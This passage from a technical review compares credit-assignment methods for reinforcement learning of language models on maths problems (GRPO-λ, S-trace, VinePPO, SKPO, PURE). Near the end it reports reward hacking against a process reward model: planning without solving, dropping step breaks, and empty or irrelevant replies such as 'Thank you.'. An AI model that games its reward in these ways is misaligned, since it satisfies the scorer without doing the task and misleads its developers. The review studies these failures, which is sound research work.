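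Parthasarathi and colleagues also try to bound the baseline's error. Their lemma states that the prompt's value exceeds the value at a later token by at most the chance that a solution has already ended by then. This holds for the average over unfinished solutions, but not for each of them. In the earlier three-step example, the value falls by 0.3, from 0.5 at the prompt to 0.2 after the mistake in step 2. If no solution ends that early, the lemma would allow no drop. The proof treats the value of one particular text as if it were the average over all texts of that length.

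Adding this limit to GRPO's advantages as a correction did not improve training. In theory, it could not change the average update, because the limit depends only on the text so far and so acts as another baseline.

### GRPO-λ's results

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on each of four sets of mathematics problems, with eight completions per prompt. They rewarded only correct answers, because in runs that also rewarded the right format, the model eventually learned to collect the easier reward. Averaged over the four training sets and five tests, the scores were:

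| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO-λ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The abstract reports an average gain of over 3 points, a gain of 4.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 30–40% better performance during training, which refers to rewards on the training problems. The four gains in the table average 3.0 points, and nearly half of that comes from the Llama model, which scored very low under GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points on its best training set, but its gains averaged 2.2 points over all four sets and were less than half a point on two of them.

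Results also varied widely across training sets. On one set, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.8% with GRPO and 37.4% with GRPO-λ at λ = 0.99. On another, GSM8K, GRPO did better, scoring 40.5% against 34.2% for GRPO-λ. One more correct answer on AIME 2024, one of the five tests, raises the five-test average by 0.7 points, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence.

The comparison changed more than the trace. The GRPO-λ runs also clamped advantages, raising any below −0.1 to −0.1, so wrong solutions received almost no penalty. The list of settings describes clamping as specific to GRPO-λ.

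Clamping alone gives hard prompts more weight relative to easy ones. It shrinks the gap in credit between a right and a wrong completion from 3.02 to 0.48 when seven of eight completions are right, but only to 2.75 when one is right. The relative weight of the harder prompt therefore rises nearly sixfold. Clamping also interacts with the trace, because credits no longer average to zero. In a group where half the solutions are right, a right one gets +1 and a wrong one gets −0.1. If stopping now and checking for another 100 tokens both succeed half the time, stopping gets an average credit of 0.45 and checking gets about 29. Training then favors continuing even when a solution is going no better than average.

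The policy moved further from its starting model under GRPO-λ than under GRPO. Parthasarathi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how clamping affects this. They call it crucial for keeping the KL divergence from exploding, but in their list of limitations they write that it makes the divergence orders of magnitude larger. They also suggest that a larger but stable divergence may help the model explore.

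### S-trace

*Beyond Uniform Credit Assignment* (Mou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces every TD error with the group advantage, but it changes how clipping works and which tokens receive credit from later ones.

GRPO-λ clips a combined ratio, the product of the probability ratios of all tokens so far, with smaller exponents for older tokens. Small changes add up in this product. At λ = 0.99, if every token in a long solution has become 0.2% more likely, the combined ratio is about 1.22, above the usual upper limit of 1.2. Clipping then removes the gradient of every token in the product. S-trace clips based only on the current token's ratio, and otherwise passes the gradient back along the trace as before. In the experiments, GRPO-λ triggered clipping more often than S-trace or GRPO throughout training.

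This rule also lets a token whose own ratio is out of bounds keep receiving gradient through later tokens whose ratios are within bounds. Mou and colleagues regard this as preserving a useful signal, but it also loosens the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability.

The second change gives S-trace, short for selective eligibility traces, its name. In each solution, only the 20% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain about what to write next receive credit from later tokens. The rest keep their ordinary GRPO credit. At λ = 0.9, a selected token far from the end has a weight of about 10 and an unselected token has a weight of 1, so the selected tokens get about 71% of the total weight. S-trace is therefore close to a simpler rule that multiplies the selected tokens' credit by ten.

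Mou and colleagues calculate that both kinds of trace add variance compared with GRPO, under simplifying assumptions that include uncorrelated gradients between tokens. If each past token's weighted gradient has a variance of σ², a full trace at λ = 0.9 adds up to about 4.3σ² to the variance of each term in the update, and the selective trace adds about 0.85σ². Mou and colleagues accept the extra variance in the hope of learning more from each sample.

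They trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems. For comparison they reran GRPO-λ without clamping, to isolate the effect of the trace, and included OPO, a method that chooses its baseline to minimize variance. They measured pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. On AIME 2024 the scores were:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPO | 32.5 | 42.3 |
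| GRPO | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | 33.2 | 46.1 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.99 | 28.1 | 53.0 |
| S-trace, λ = 0.9 | 37.2 | 56.6 |

Without clamping, GRPO-λ performed worse than GRPO on the smaller model and better on the larger one. Mou and colleagues conclude that it does not outperform GRPO overall. Clamping may therefore account for part of the original gains, although the two studies also used different models, training data and length limits. OPO's low-variance baseline did not produce the best model at either size.

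Averaged over five tests, S-trace's lead over GRPO is much smaller than on AIME 2024, at 0.5 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 3.2 points on the 4-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, S-trace averaged 64.7%, against 60.6% for GRPO-λ at λ = 0.9. When tokens were selected at random instead of by uncertainty, S-trace's average fell to 61.1%, so most of its advantage over GRPO-λ comes from which tokens it selects rather than from applying the trace to fewer of them.

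The results on Qwen3-8B are more mixed:

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.6 | 41.8 | 28.5 | 46.6 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | 57.9 | 46.8 | 31.1 | 45.3 |
| S-trace, λ = 0.9 | 58.6 | 56.6 | 32.5 | 49.2 |

GRPO was 11 points ahead of S-trace on AIME 2024 and 15 points behind on AIME 2025, although the two tests have the same format. A 2.6-point difference in the average is weak evidence that either method is better when the results vary this much between tests.

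### Why traces made answers shorter

In these experiments, answers shortened faster with traces than under GRPO, and fastest with S-trace. On Qwen3-4B, S-trace and GRPO-λ also reached much lower minimum lengths than GRPO. All methods on that model used the same outcome reward, training problems and length limit, so the credit rule changed the model's behaviour. In other studies, GRPO's division by length and PPO's value model also changed behaviour without a change in the reward.

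Mou and colleagues suggest that useless tokens pile up towards the end of a solution. Uniform credit reinforces them with all the others, while traces put more emphasis on earlier tokens. As the policy becomes more certain about these early tokens, they may make useless continuations less likely.

The computed weights do not support this explanation well. At λ = 0.9, the dense trace gives the last token a weight of 1, but every token more than about 43 places from the end has a weight between 9.9 and 10. In a solution of 1,500 tokens, the first token and the thousandth have practically the same weight. The trace gives less credit to the last few lines, but about the same credit to the first half of a solution as to most of the second. In S-trace, which shortened answers most, a token's weight depends mainly on uncertainty rather than position.

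A comparison of three values of λ raises the same difficulty. Mou and colleagues ran S-trace on Qwen3-4B without selecting tokens. After one pass through the training data, λ = 0.9 scored 51.6% on AIME 2024, while 0.8 and 0.7 each scored about 44%. The λ = 0.9 run also ended with the shortest answers. They attribute these results to credit assignment over a long horizon, but at λ = 0.9 the horizon is only about ten tokens. Outside the last few dozen tokens, all three settings give nearly uniform credit, with weights of about 10 for λ = 0.9, 5 for 0.8 and 3.3 for 0.7.

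The length limit probably explains part of the shortening. Training cut solutions off at 2,048 tokens, or 3,072 for the largest model, and a solution without a final answer normally counts as wrong. Writing less therefore raises the reward under any credit rule, and a method that learns faster should shorten answers sooner. However, GRPO-λ also shortened answers faster than GRPO without scoring better overall.

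Frequent clipping is an unlikely cause. GSPO, which gives all tokens equal credit and clips one ratio for the whole solution, also clipped more often than GRPO. But on Qwen3-4B, its answers were about as long as GRPO's for much of training and longer towards the end.

The bias from the changing weights near the end doesn't explain the shortening either. If many solutions hit the limit, they pull down the group mean, so a solution about to finish in time is doing better than average. The trace would then favour continuing.

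For S-trace, the selection of uncertain tokens offers a simpler explanation. S-trace probably often selects words that begin another check or a new approach, such as "wait" or "alternatively". If the solution later reaches the limit, such a word gets about ten times the penalty it would get under GRPO. Counting these words during training would test this explanation.

The shorter answers under GRPO-λ's dense trace need a different explanation. One possible explanation is the larger reward gradient, although the KL penalty in these runs was already small. A GRPO run with every advantage multiplied by ten would test this. Without clipping, the credit in that run would almost match that of GRPO-λ at λ = 0.9, except in the last few dozen tokens. If the answers became just as short, the cause would be the size of the credit rather than how the trace distributes it.

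## Step values measured by sampling continuations

GRPO-λ and S-trace vary the credit of a token without any new evidence about which steps helped. Sampling provides that evidence. A program stops a solution after a step, lets the policy finish it k times, and counts how many of these continuations reach the right answer. The share of successes is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value at that point, and the step's credit is the change in this share across it:

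credit of step t = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), where V̂(s) = (correct continuations from s) / k

If three of four continuations sampled from just before a step succeed, and only one of four sampled from just after it does, the step gets −0.5. At the end of the solution, the actual outcome replaces V̂.

A step's credit is the TD error, computed with measured values instead of predicted ones. Each estimate uses fresh continuations from the current policy, so the credit is unbiased for any number of continuations k, even k = 1. The method therefore works like GAE at λ = 0 without the bias of bootstrapping, but the estimates are noisy and take a lot of compute.

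### How noisy the estimates are

If a continuation succeeds with probability p, an estimate from k continuations has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). For p = 1/2 and k = 4, this is 0.25. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard deviation is about 0.35. Using the outcome minus a correct baseline as the credit gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so four continuations reduce the noise by about 30%. With two continuations the standard deviation is also 0.5, and with one it is 0.71.

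Most steps change the success rate by far less than 0.35. Suppose a step raises it from 55% to 60%. With four continuations sampled before the step and four after it, the estimated success rate rises 42% of the time, stays the same 27% of the time and falls 31% of the time. About 780 continuations before the step and 780 after it would be needed to make the true difference twice the standard deviation of its estimate.

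Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, argue that sign errors make Monte Carlo step rewards worse than plain GRPO at practical sample sizes. They simulated groups of eight partial solutions and checked whether each estimated value fell on the correct side of the group's average. When the true values were close together, all eight signs were correct less than half the time, even with 512 continuations per partial solution.

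Sign errors alone cannot explain why averaging eight continuations would do worse than GRPO, because GRPO's credit for early tokens is noisier. Each token's credit in GRPO depends on the outcome of one completion, which amounts to a single continuation from that token. Averaging the outcomes of eight continuations cuts the variance to an eighth.

The noise can also be much smaller than in the worst case of p = 1/2. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Singh and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.010 for estimates from four continuations. This is a typical error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the worst case. Most partial solutions must therefore have been almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Continuation sampling contributed only about 4% of the mean squared size of the update. Their method adds the step credit to the ordinary group advantage, which contributed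 most of the rest.

### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaces PPO's value model with these estimates and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, uses them only to measure values, and gives all tokens in a step the same credit. A 2015 algorithm had already measured values by restarting from intermediate states, but few simulated environments allow that. Restarting a language model only requires giving it the partial text as a prompt.

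The VinePPO paper reports training RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both models and both datasets, with a wider gap on MATH. Sampling continuations made each iteration up to five times slower on RhoMath and up to twice as slow on DeepSeekMath. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates and in a third of the time on RhoMath, and with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two thirds of the time on DeepSeekMath. On RhoMath, sampling nine continuations gave higher accuracy and faster progress per hour than sampling one or three.

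Sampling continuations can also test PPO's value model. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step to get reference values with a standard error of at most 0.03. The value model looked well trained by the usual measure, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. But for most of training, it identified the best of five possible next steps from the same point barely more often than chance. A value model can get a high explained variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't rank the steps within a solution.

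The value model's predictions also came within 0.05 of the reference for at most about 65% of steps, while VinePPO's estimates did so for 70% to 90%. VinePPO's high share depends on the problems as well as the method. An estimate from nine continuations is always a multiple of 1/9, so it can't be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5 (the closest multiples are 4/9 and 5/9). Many steps must have had values near 0 or 1, where a few continuations are enough for an accurate estimate.

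In the accuracy comparison, every method used 64 completions per question, and VinePPO used its continuations in addition to these. VinePPO's time savings are relative to PPO. GRPO, which has no value model, is harder to beat on compute.

### Values under a second policy

The continuations can come from a model other than the one being trained. In *Rewarding Progress* (2025), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues reward each step for its progress, which is the change it makes in the chance that a second policy, the prover, succeeds. This can help when the model being trained fails from every partial solution, because its own success rate is then zero before and after each step. A somewhat stronger prover may succeed from the good partial solutions and fail from the bad ones. If the prover succeeds from all of them, progress is zero at every step and the rewards are again useless.

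A prover's values can also rank steps differently from the trained model's. Suppose a problem has two openings, and both policies choose each half the time:

| | Success after A | Success after B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 20% | 60% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Prover | 90% | 70% | +0.1 | −0.1 |

If training adds α times the prover's progress to the model's own advantage, opening A gets −0.2 + 0.1α. When α is above 2, training favors the opening from which the model currently fails more often. This is a bias relative to the model's current success rate, but it may improve later results if the model learns to finish A as well as the prover does.

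The bias appears only if each step gets credit for its own progress alone. If a step also gets credit for all later progress, the prover does not affect the average update, which agrees with Jia and colleagues' result on reference policies.

Teng and colleagues compared three trained models by cutting correct solutions from them into 100 segments each and having GPT-5-nano, a stronger model, continue from each segment eight times. They reasoned that models trained on the same data tend to continue in similar ways, so sampling noise would hide small differences between them, while a stronger model would spread the values over a wider range. Between 20% and 50% of the way through the solutions, GPT-5-nano succeeded more often with text from the model trained with SKPO, their own method. The weaker model that wrote this text may not benefit from it equally. Because GPT-5-nano received the partial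 solution inside an instruction, Teng and colleagues treat its success rates as useful only for comparison.

### What continuations cost

Every continuation has to run until it reaches an answer. Suppose a solution has n steps of equal length, and each continuation is as long as the part of the solution it replaces. Sampling k continuations from each of the n − 1 points between steps then adds k(n − 1)/2 times the solution's length. With six steps and k = 4, the continuations total 10 times the solution's length, or 91% of all generated tokens. Singh and colleagues measured the same share when they cut completions at five fixed positions.

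A rough calculation suggests that spending the same tokens on extra completions reduces variance more than measuring step values does. The calculation assumes that a prompt has a success rate of 1/2, that each of six steps settles an equal part of the uncertainty about the outcome, and that the gradients of different tokens are equal in size and unrelated. If every token is credited with the outcome minus 0.5, the variance of the credit is 0.25. With step values measured from k = 4 continuations per estimate, the variance is about 0.094, of which 0.042 comes from real changes in value and 0.052 from sampling. This reduces the variance by a factor of 2.7 but takes 11 times as many tokens. Averaging over 11 ordinary completions would reduce it by a factor of 11 for the same number of tokens.

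Singh and colleagues tested the trade-off in training. Their study had 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and they tried the Monte Carlo reward on four of the models. Each update used eight completions for each of eight MATH problems. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, 12.25 million for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and also compared methods after equal training time.

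With k = 4, the reward led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after an equal number of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points after an equal number of tokens. The Monte Carlo runs had made 50 updates by then and outcome-only GRPO 584. Twelve new pairs of runs for each k gave these differences from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points:

| k | Tokens spent on continuations | Updates within budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
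|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The deficits are smaller when measured in time rather than tokens because the model does not train on the continuations and the software generates them in large batches. A run with k = 4 used up its tokens in 0.14 hours, while outcome-only GRPO took 0.43 hours.

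Singh and colleagues found that extra continuations hardly improved the updates, so a single continuation (k = 1) did best once they accounted for compute. In VinePPO, nine continuations did better than one. VinePPO uses the measured changes in value as the whole credit, so their noise fully affects the updates. Singh and colleagues added these changes to the group advantage, which was already the main source of noise, so measuring them more precisely helped little.

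The k = 4 reward also did worse at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models, by 8 to 10 points, and on GSM8K, by 9.8 points. Part of the original deficit came from a limit of 380 tokens per completion. The untrained model hit this limit 73% of the time and had to learn to finish sooner, which put methods with few updates at a disadvantage. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

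The equal-time comparisons in the table end when the Monte Carlo runs exhaust their tokens, which leaves open whether these methods would catch up later. Another experiment, with the 768-token limit and eight runs per method, therefore let every method train for at least as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its budget, about 1.3 hours on slower hardware. In that time outcome-only GRPO rose from 36.1% to 46.7%. The others differed from it by:

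| Method | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reward, k = 4 | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| Monte Carlo reward, k = 1 | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style credit, four updates per batch | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| k = 2, with training on the continuations too | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the four methods showed a gain, although the interval for k = 1 includes a small one. On average, k = 1 reached 46.7% after 25% more time. The VinePPO-style variant improved fastest at first and then levelled off near 45%. Training on the continuations instead of discarding them raised the time per update from 6 seconds to 45.

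### Cheaper estimates

Singh and colleagues also tried a simple value model, a linear regression on the policy's internal activations. It needs no continuations but is much less accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.057, while the true values had a variance of 0.076, so it explained only about a quarter of their variance, compared with about 87% for estimates from four continuations.

Crediting each segment with the change in the regression's predicted value, which relies on bootstrapping, left accuracy 0.4 points below outcome-only GRPO at equal tokens, a difference within the noise. Subtracting the predicted value from the outcome, as a baseline, put accuracy 0.7 points above GRPO, but only at the last evaluation. Fitting the regression added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal training time the first method trailed GRPO by 1.2 points and the second by 0.7.

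The bootstrapped version also shortened completions by 16% on the Qwen3 models and 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A bootstrapped value model had a similar but far stronger effect in ByteDance's PPO experiments.

A pilot with three runs per method compared the same two roles for a ready-made process reward model. When its step scores were used as rewards, with or without the outcome reward, the policy stopped marking its final answers in the required format and accuracy fell to about 4%. Outcome-only GRPO reached about 41%, and using the scores only as a baseline gave accuracy within noise of that.

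SKPO, the method of Teng and colleagues, measures a value at only one point per prompt. It generates eight openings in parallel, stops them somewhere between a sixth and a half of the usual length, keeps one and continues it eight times. The opening's credit is the average reward of these continuations minus a running average for that prompt. GRPO trains the continuations. The procedure takes about as long as ordinary GRPO with eight completions.

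On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SKPO averaged 42.5% over eight tests, against 30.2% for GRPO and 40.9% for the best other method. The measured value explains only a small part of the lead over GRPO. Replacing it with the outcome of a single completion lowered the average on six mathematics tests by 2.1 points, while alternating between two fixed cutting points lowered it by 8.6. SKPO also repeats the problem after the opening, so the model can ignore the opening and start again. The estimate therefore measures how useful the opening is as a hint, which can differ from its value as the first part of a solution.

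### Updates that point the right way and still do harm

Researchers can test a step reward before a full training run by comparing its update on a fixed batch with a separate estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. Singh and colleagues examined two such tests. One, the efficiency test, estimates how much one gradient step of ideal size could improve accuracy, accounting for noise. With k = 4, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token.

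Per token, this test ranked k = 1, 2 and 4 in the same order as training did, but it overestimated small gains. For the two versions of the linear value model, it implied average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points during training, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. Across five rewards, it overestimated accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points, as much as the gains it was supposed to detect. The test describes a single ideal step from the initial policy, while training takes hundreds of steps with a fixed learning rate as the policy changes.

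The alignment test compares only the directions of the two updates. It removes the part of each update that could also come from reweighting whole completions, then computes the cosine between what remains. A cosine of 1 means the remaining parts point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Singh and colleagues compared alignment with training results in separate experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They stopped after 32 updates regardless of the compute used, set the learning rate ten times higher, and measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. They centred the Monte Carlo credit (k = 4) within each completion, rescaled it and added it to the group advantage with a weight α. With α of 1 or less, accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO. With α = 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points below outcome-only GRPO and 7.1 points below its starting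 level.

The update stayed well aligned with an independently sampled reference while greedy accuracy at high weight fell from 25% to 12%. Their cosine similarity was between 0.969 and 1.000 at checkpoints from two pairs of runs. Solutions stayed about the same length, but the policy's token choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

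A cosine compares only directions, so it can't show whether a step is too long. For example, with a single parameter x and a loss of x²/2, the best value is 0. If training starts at x = 1 and each step is 2.5 times the gradient, x moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. Each step points toward 0 but overshoots it and ends farther away than it started.

Language-model training is more complicated because gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer limit the size of each update, but many updates in a consistent direction can still add up to a large change. A control experiment with α = 4 fits this explanation. The real credits left accuracy 7.4 points lower than the same credits shuffled among the segments of each completion. Shuffling keeps the credits the same size but removes their information, so their updates point in unrelated directions and largely cancel over time.

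Over-optimization usually refers to a different problem, in which a proxy reward keeps rising after it stops tracking the real goal. High alignment doesn't rule this out, because the reward and the reference gradient share some errors. Both used continuations of at most 200 tokens, although a completion could have 380, so both counted some long but correct solutions as failures. Runs at α = 5 with a lower learning rate and full-length continuations in the reference would help separate the two explanations.

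The harm did not rise steadily with the weight α. On a 7-billion-parameter model, three of five runs collapsed at α = 5 and three of five at α = 8, but none collapsed at 12 or 16. No weight beat outcome-only GRPO on average.

### What a test on long solutions would need

Singh and colleagues describe their VinePPO-style variant as an adaptation. It sampled four continuations at fixed positions and collected 64 completions before each round of updates, whereas VinePPO samples nine continuations at every reasoning step and collects 512 completions. VinePPO also starts from models fine-tuned on the task and penalizes divergence from the starting model. Such details can change how the methods rank. In pilots with three runs per method, making four updates per batch instead of one raised the k = 4 reward's accuracy by 7.7 points at equal tokens and lowered that of outcome-only GRPO by 5.9. The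 study also used small models and completions of at most 768 tokens. It therefore does not show that VinePPO fails in its original setting, or that measured step values would fail on solutions of 20,000 tokens.

Continuations can be a better use of tokens than extra completions when a few steps decide most of the outcome. Suppose a solution has a success rate of 1/2 until a short step nine tenths of the way through determines whether the answer is correct. Sampling nine continuations just before that step and nine just after it adds only about 1.7 solution lengths, because little text remains to be written. This reduces the variance of the credit about ninefold while the number of tokens rises 2.7-fold. Greater length alone does not give continuations this advantage. With a fixed number of steps, continuations and completions lengthen in proportion, so the rough calculation above gives the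 same result.

A good test would cut the reasoning where the value is likely to change, and finding these places must take little compute. TreeRL, another method that samples continuations, branches at the tokens where the policy is most uncertain, but uncertainty about the next token does not always mean that the choice matters.

The token budget would have to be far larger. A completion of 23,000 tokens, plus four continuations from each of five evenly spaced cuts, takes 253,000 tokens. One update on 64 such completions would use 16 million tokens, more than the whole budget of a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The length limit would also have to be high enough for most solutions to finish.

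Outcome-only GRPO would also need its own tuning. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, more than any step reward did with the same number of tokens or the same amount of time. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change lowered it by about 3 points. The test should also continue beyond the stage where the method that improves fastest early on is ahead. It should report both tokens and GPU time, because how long generation takes relative to training depends on the hardware and the length of the solutions.

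## Adding up step scores or taking the lowest: the PURE experiments

A process reward model scores a step without sampling any continuations, so scoring every step of every completion during training is practical. Training must then turn these scores into credit for each step. The usual approach is to use the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, but this lets high-scoring steps offset a wrong one.

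Suppose sound steps score above zero and wrong steps below. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9 totals 1.9, more than the 1.5 for an error-free solution with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Taking the lowest score instead ranks the error-free solution higher, at 0.5 against −0.8. Summing also gives the wrong step positive credit before any baseline is subtracted, because the good step after it raises its return to −0.8 + 0.9 = +0.1.

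Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call adding up step scores the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. In an earlier blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they rejected the product of the scores because it can't handle negative scores and shrinks to zero in long solutions. Researchers already use the lowest score at test time, when a model writes many solutions and a program picks the one whose worst step scores highest. Training is a harder test of a PRM than this kind of selection, because the policy can adapt to the PRM's mistakes.

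### Turning the lowest score into credit

Take a solution with n steps, scores r₁ to rₙ and a worst step w. PURE gives step t the return

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one get the same score because they led to it, and later steps get zero because they did not change the minimum.

To obtain these returns from software that adds up rewards, PURE first rescales each score:

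r*ᵢ = rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all the others go to zero, so the sum from step t onwards equals Gₜ. The main experiments use T = 0.1, which changes the four scores in the example to almost exactly 0, 0, −0.8 and 0. The credits are then −0.8 for each of the first three steps and 0 for the last.

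Cheng and colleagues compare the two rules on a nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps contain only planning. They calculated the credits with T = 1, and the last column below uses the same formula with T = 0.1. All credits are shown before the baseline is applied.

| Step | PRM score | Sum | Minimum, T = 1 | Minimum, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
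| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum strongly encourages planning and discourages everything after it, including steps 4 and 6, which scored well. The minimum at T = 1 discourages every step, most of all step 5, the first with a negative score. At T = 0.1, the first five steps get the same penalty, so credit across them is as uniform as in GRPO.

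### Results with and without checked answers

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people labelled each step. They used about 8,000 problems from MATH to train three Qwen2.5 models. For each problem, they sampled eight completions and used the average reward of the other seven as the baseline for each one. The reward came from checked final answers, from the PRM, or from both. In the runs that used both, only 800 problems had checked answers.

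With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the 800 checked answers. By step 80, the average test score was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the lowest step score, training was stable for more than 200 steps in both cases. With the PRM alone, reward hacking appeared at step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. With the 800 checked answers, training stayed stable for all 500 steps.

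The average scores on five mathematics tests, all with the minimum where a PRM was involved, were:

| Base model | Untrained (%) | Checked answers only (%) | PRM only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

These scores come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so the PRM-only column doesn't show the damage from later reward hacking. The 49.3 appears to be a mistake, because the five test scores behind it average 48.3, the same as the average with checked answers only.

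The mixed model scored 53.3, but its lead comes mostly from AMC23, a test with 40 problems. It solved 82.5% of them, and the other two trained models solved 60%. On the remaining four tests, its lead is less than one point. The mixed reward's lead on the other two base models doesn't depend on AMC23, so those results are better evidence for mixing. PRM rewards also sped up learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where runs with a PRM reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as the run with checked answers only in about 30% of the training steps.

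The team's training records, *Logs of PURE*, include runs with different numbers of checked answers. When the lowest step score was used, the average was 48.3% with 80 checked answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. Without AMC23, the averages were 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.6%, so going from 800 to 8,000 checked answers made little difference.

In the same records, training with summed scores was also stable when all 8,000 problems had checked answers. The model averaged 51.2%, slightly above the 50.9% it averaged when trained with the minimum. Summing is therefore dangerous mainly when few checked answers are available to counter the PRM's errors.

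The comparison also doesn't separate the form of the credit from its size. A sum grows with the number of steps, while the minimum stays within the range of a single score, so the PRM had far more influence in the summed runs. Averaging the scores would still let high scores offset low ones, but would remove most of the difference in size. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that mixed the average step score with the outcome on every problem. Training did not collapse, but three Qwen3 models scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than they did with GRPO. These runs used a different PRM and more checked answers than PURE's mixed runs, so they don't settle whether form or size explains PURE's results.

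### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways models gamed the PRM. In one example, the problem was to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model wrote seven steps with headings, each describing an operation such as combining constants or applying an identity. In the last step, it proposed adding up the results, but it had never calculated any.

This hack works only if the PRM overrates planning and the step scores are summed. In the nine-step solution above, the scores of the three planning steps add up to 2.71, while all nine add up to 2.54. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the attempt to solve the problem.

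### One enormous step

The program starts a new step at every blank line. In one experiment, the model learned to leave out blank lines, so the PRM gave the whole solution a single score. In one such solution, the model calculates the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It misplaces the triangle's corners and gets √545 instead of 30.

The baseline caused this, because this version subtracted the other completions' average reward per step from every step, and the subtractions added up along the solution. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions both have a minimum step score of 0.5. At the first step, a solution with ten steps gets 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5, while one with a single step gets 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. A negative average favors solutions with more steps instead, but in the logged run the number of steps per answer fell to one.

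PURE's final version subtracts the same amount from every token's credit, regardless of the number of steps. It calculates this amount by dividing by the maximum completion length instead of the actual length. The next section covers other reward designs that led models to add or drop steps.

### Empty and irrelevant replies

At step 270, the model hacked the reward in a third way, by replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or writing nothing. This happened in every experiment that used only the PRM.

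Cheng and colleagues trace it to the PRM's architecture. The PRM scores each step from the problem and the text so far, with no information about whether anything follows. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, so it can score well even when it is the entire reply. They suggest a generative PRM, which writes out its judgment, as a possible remedy. *CAPO* (2025) uses a language model in this role to read a complete solution and mark every wrong step, and penalizes only those steps.

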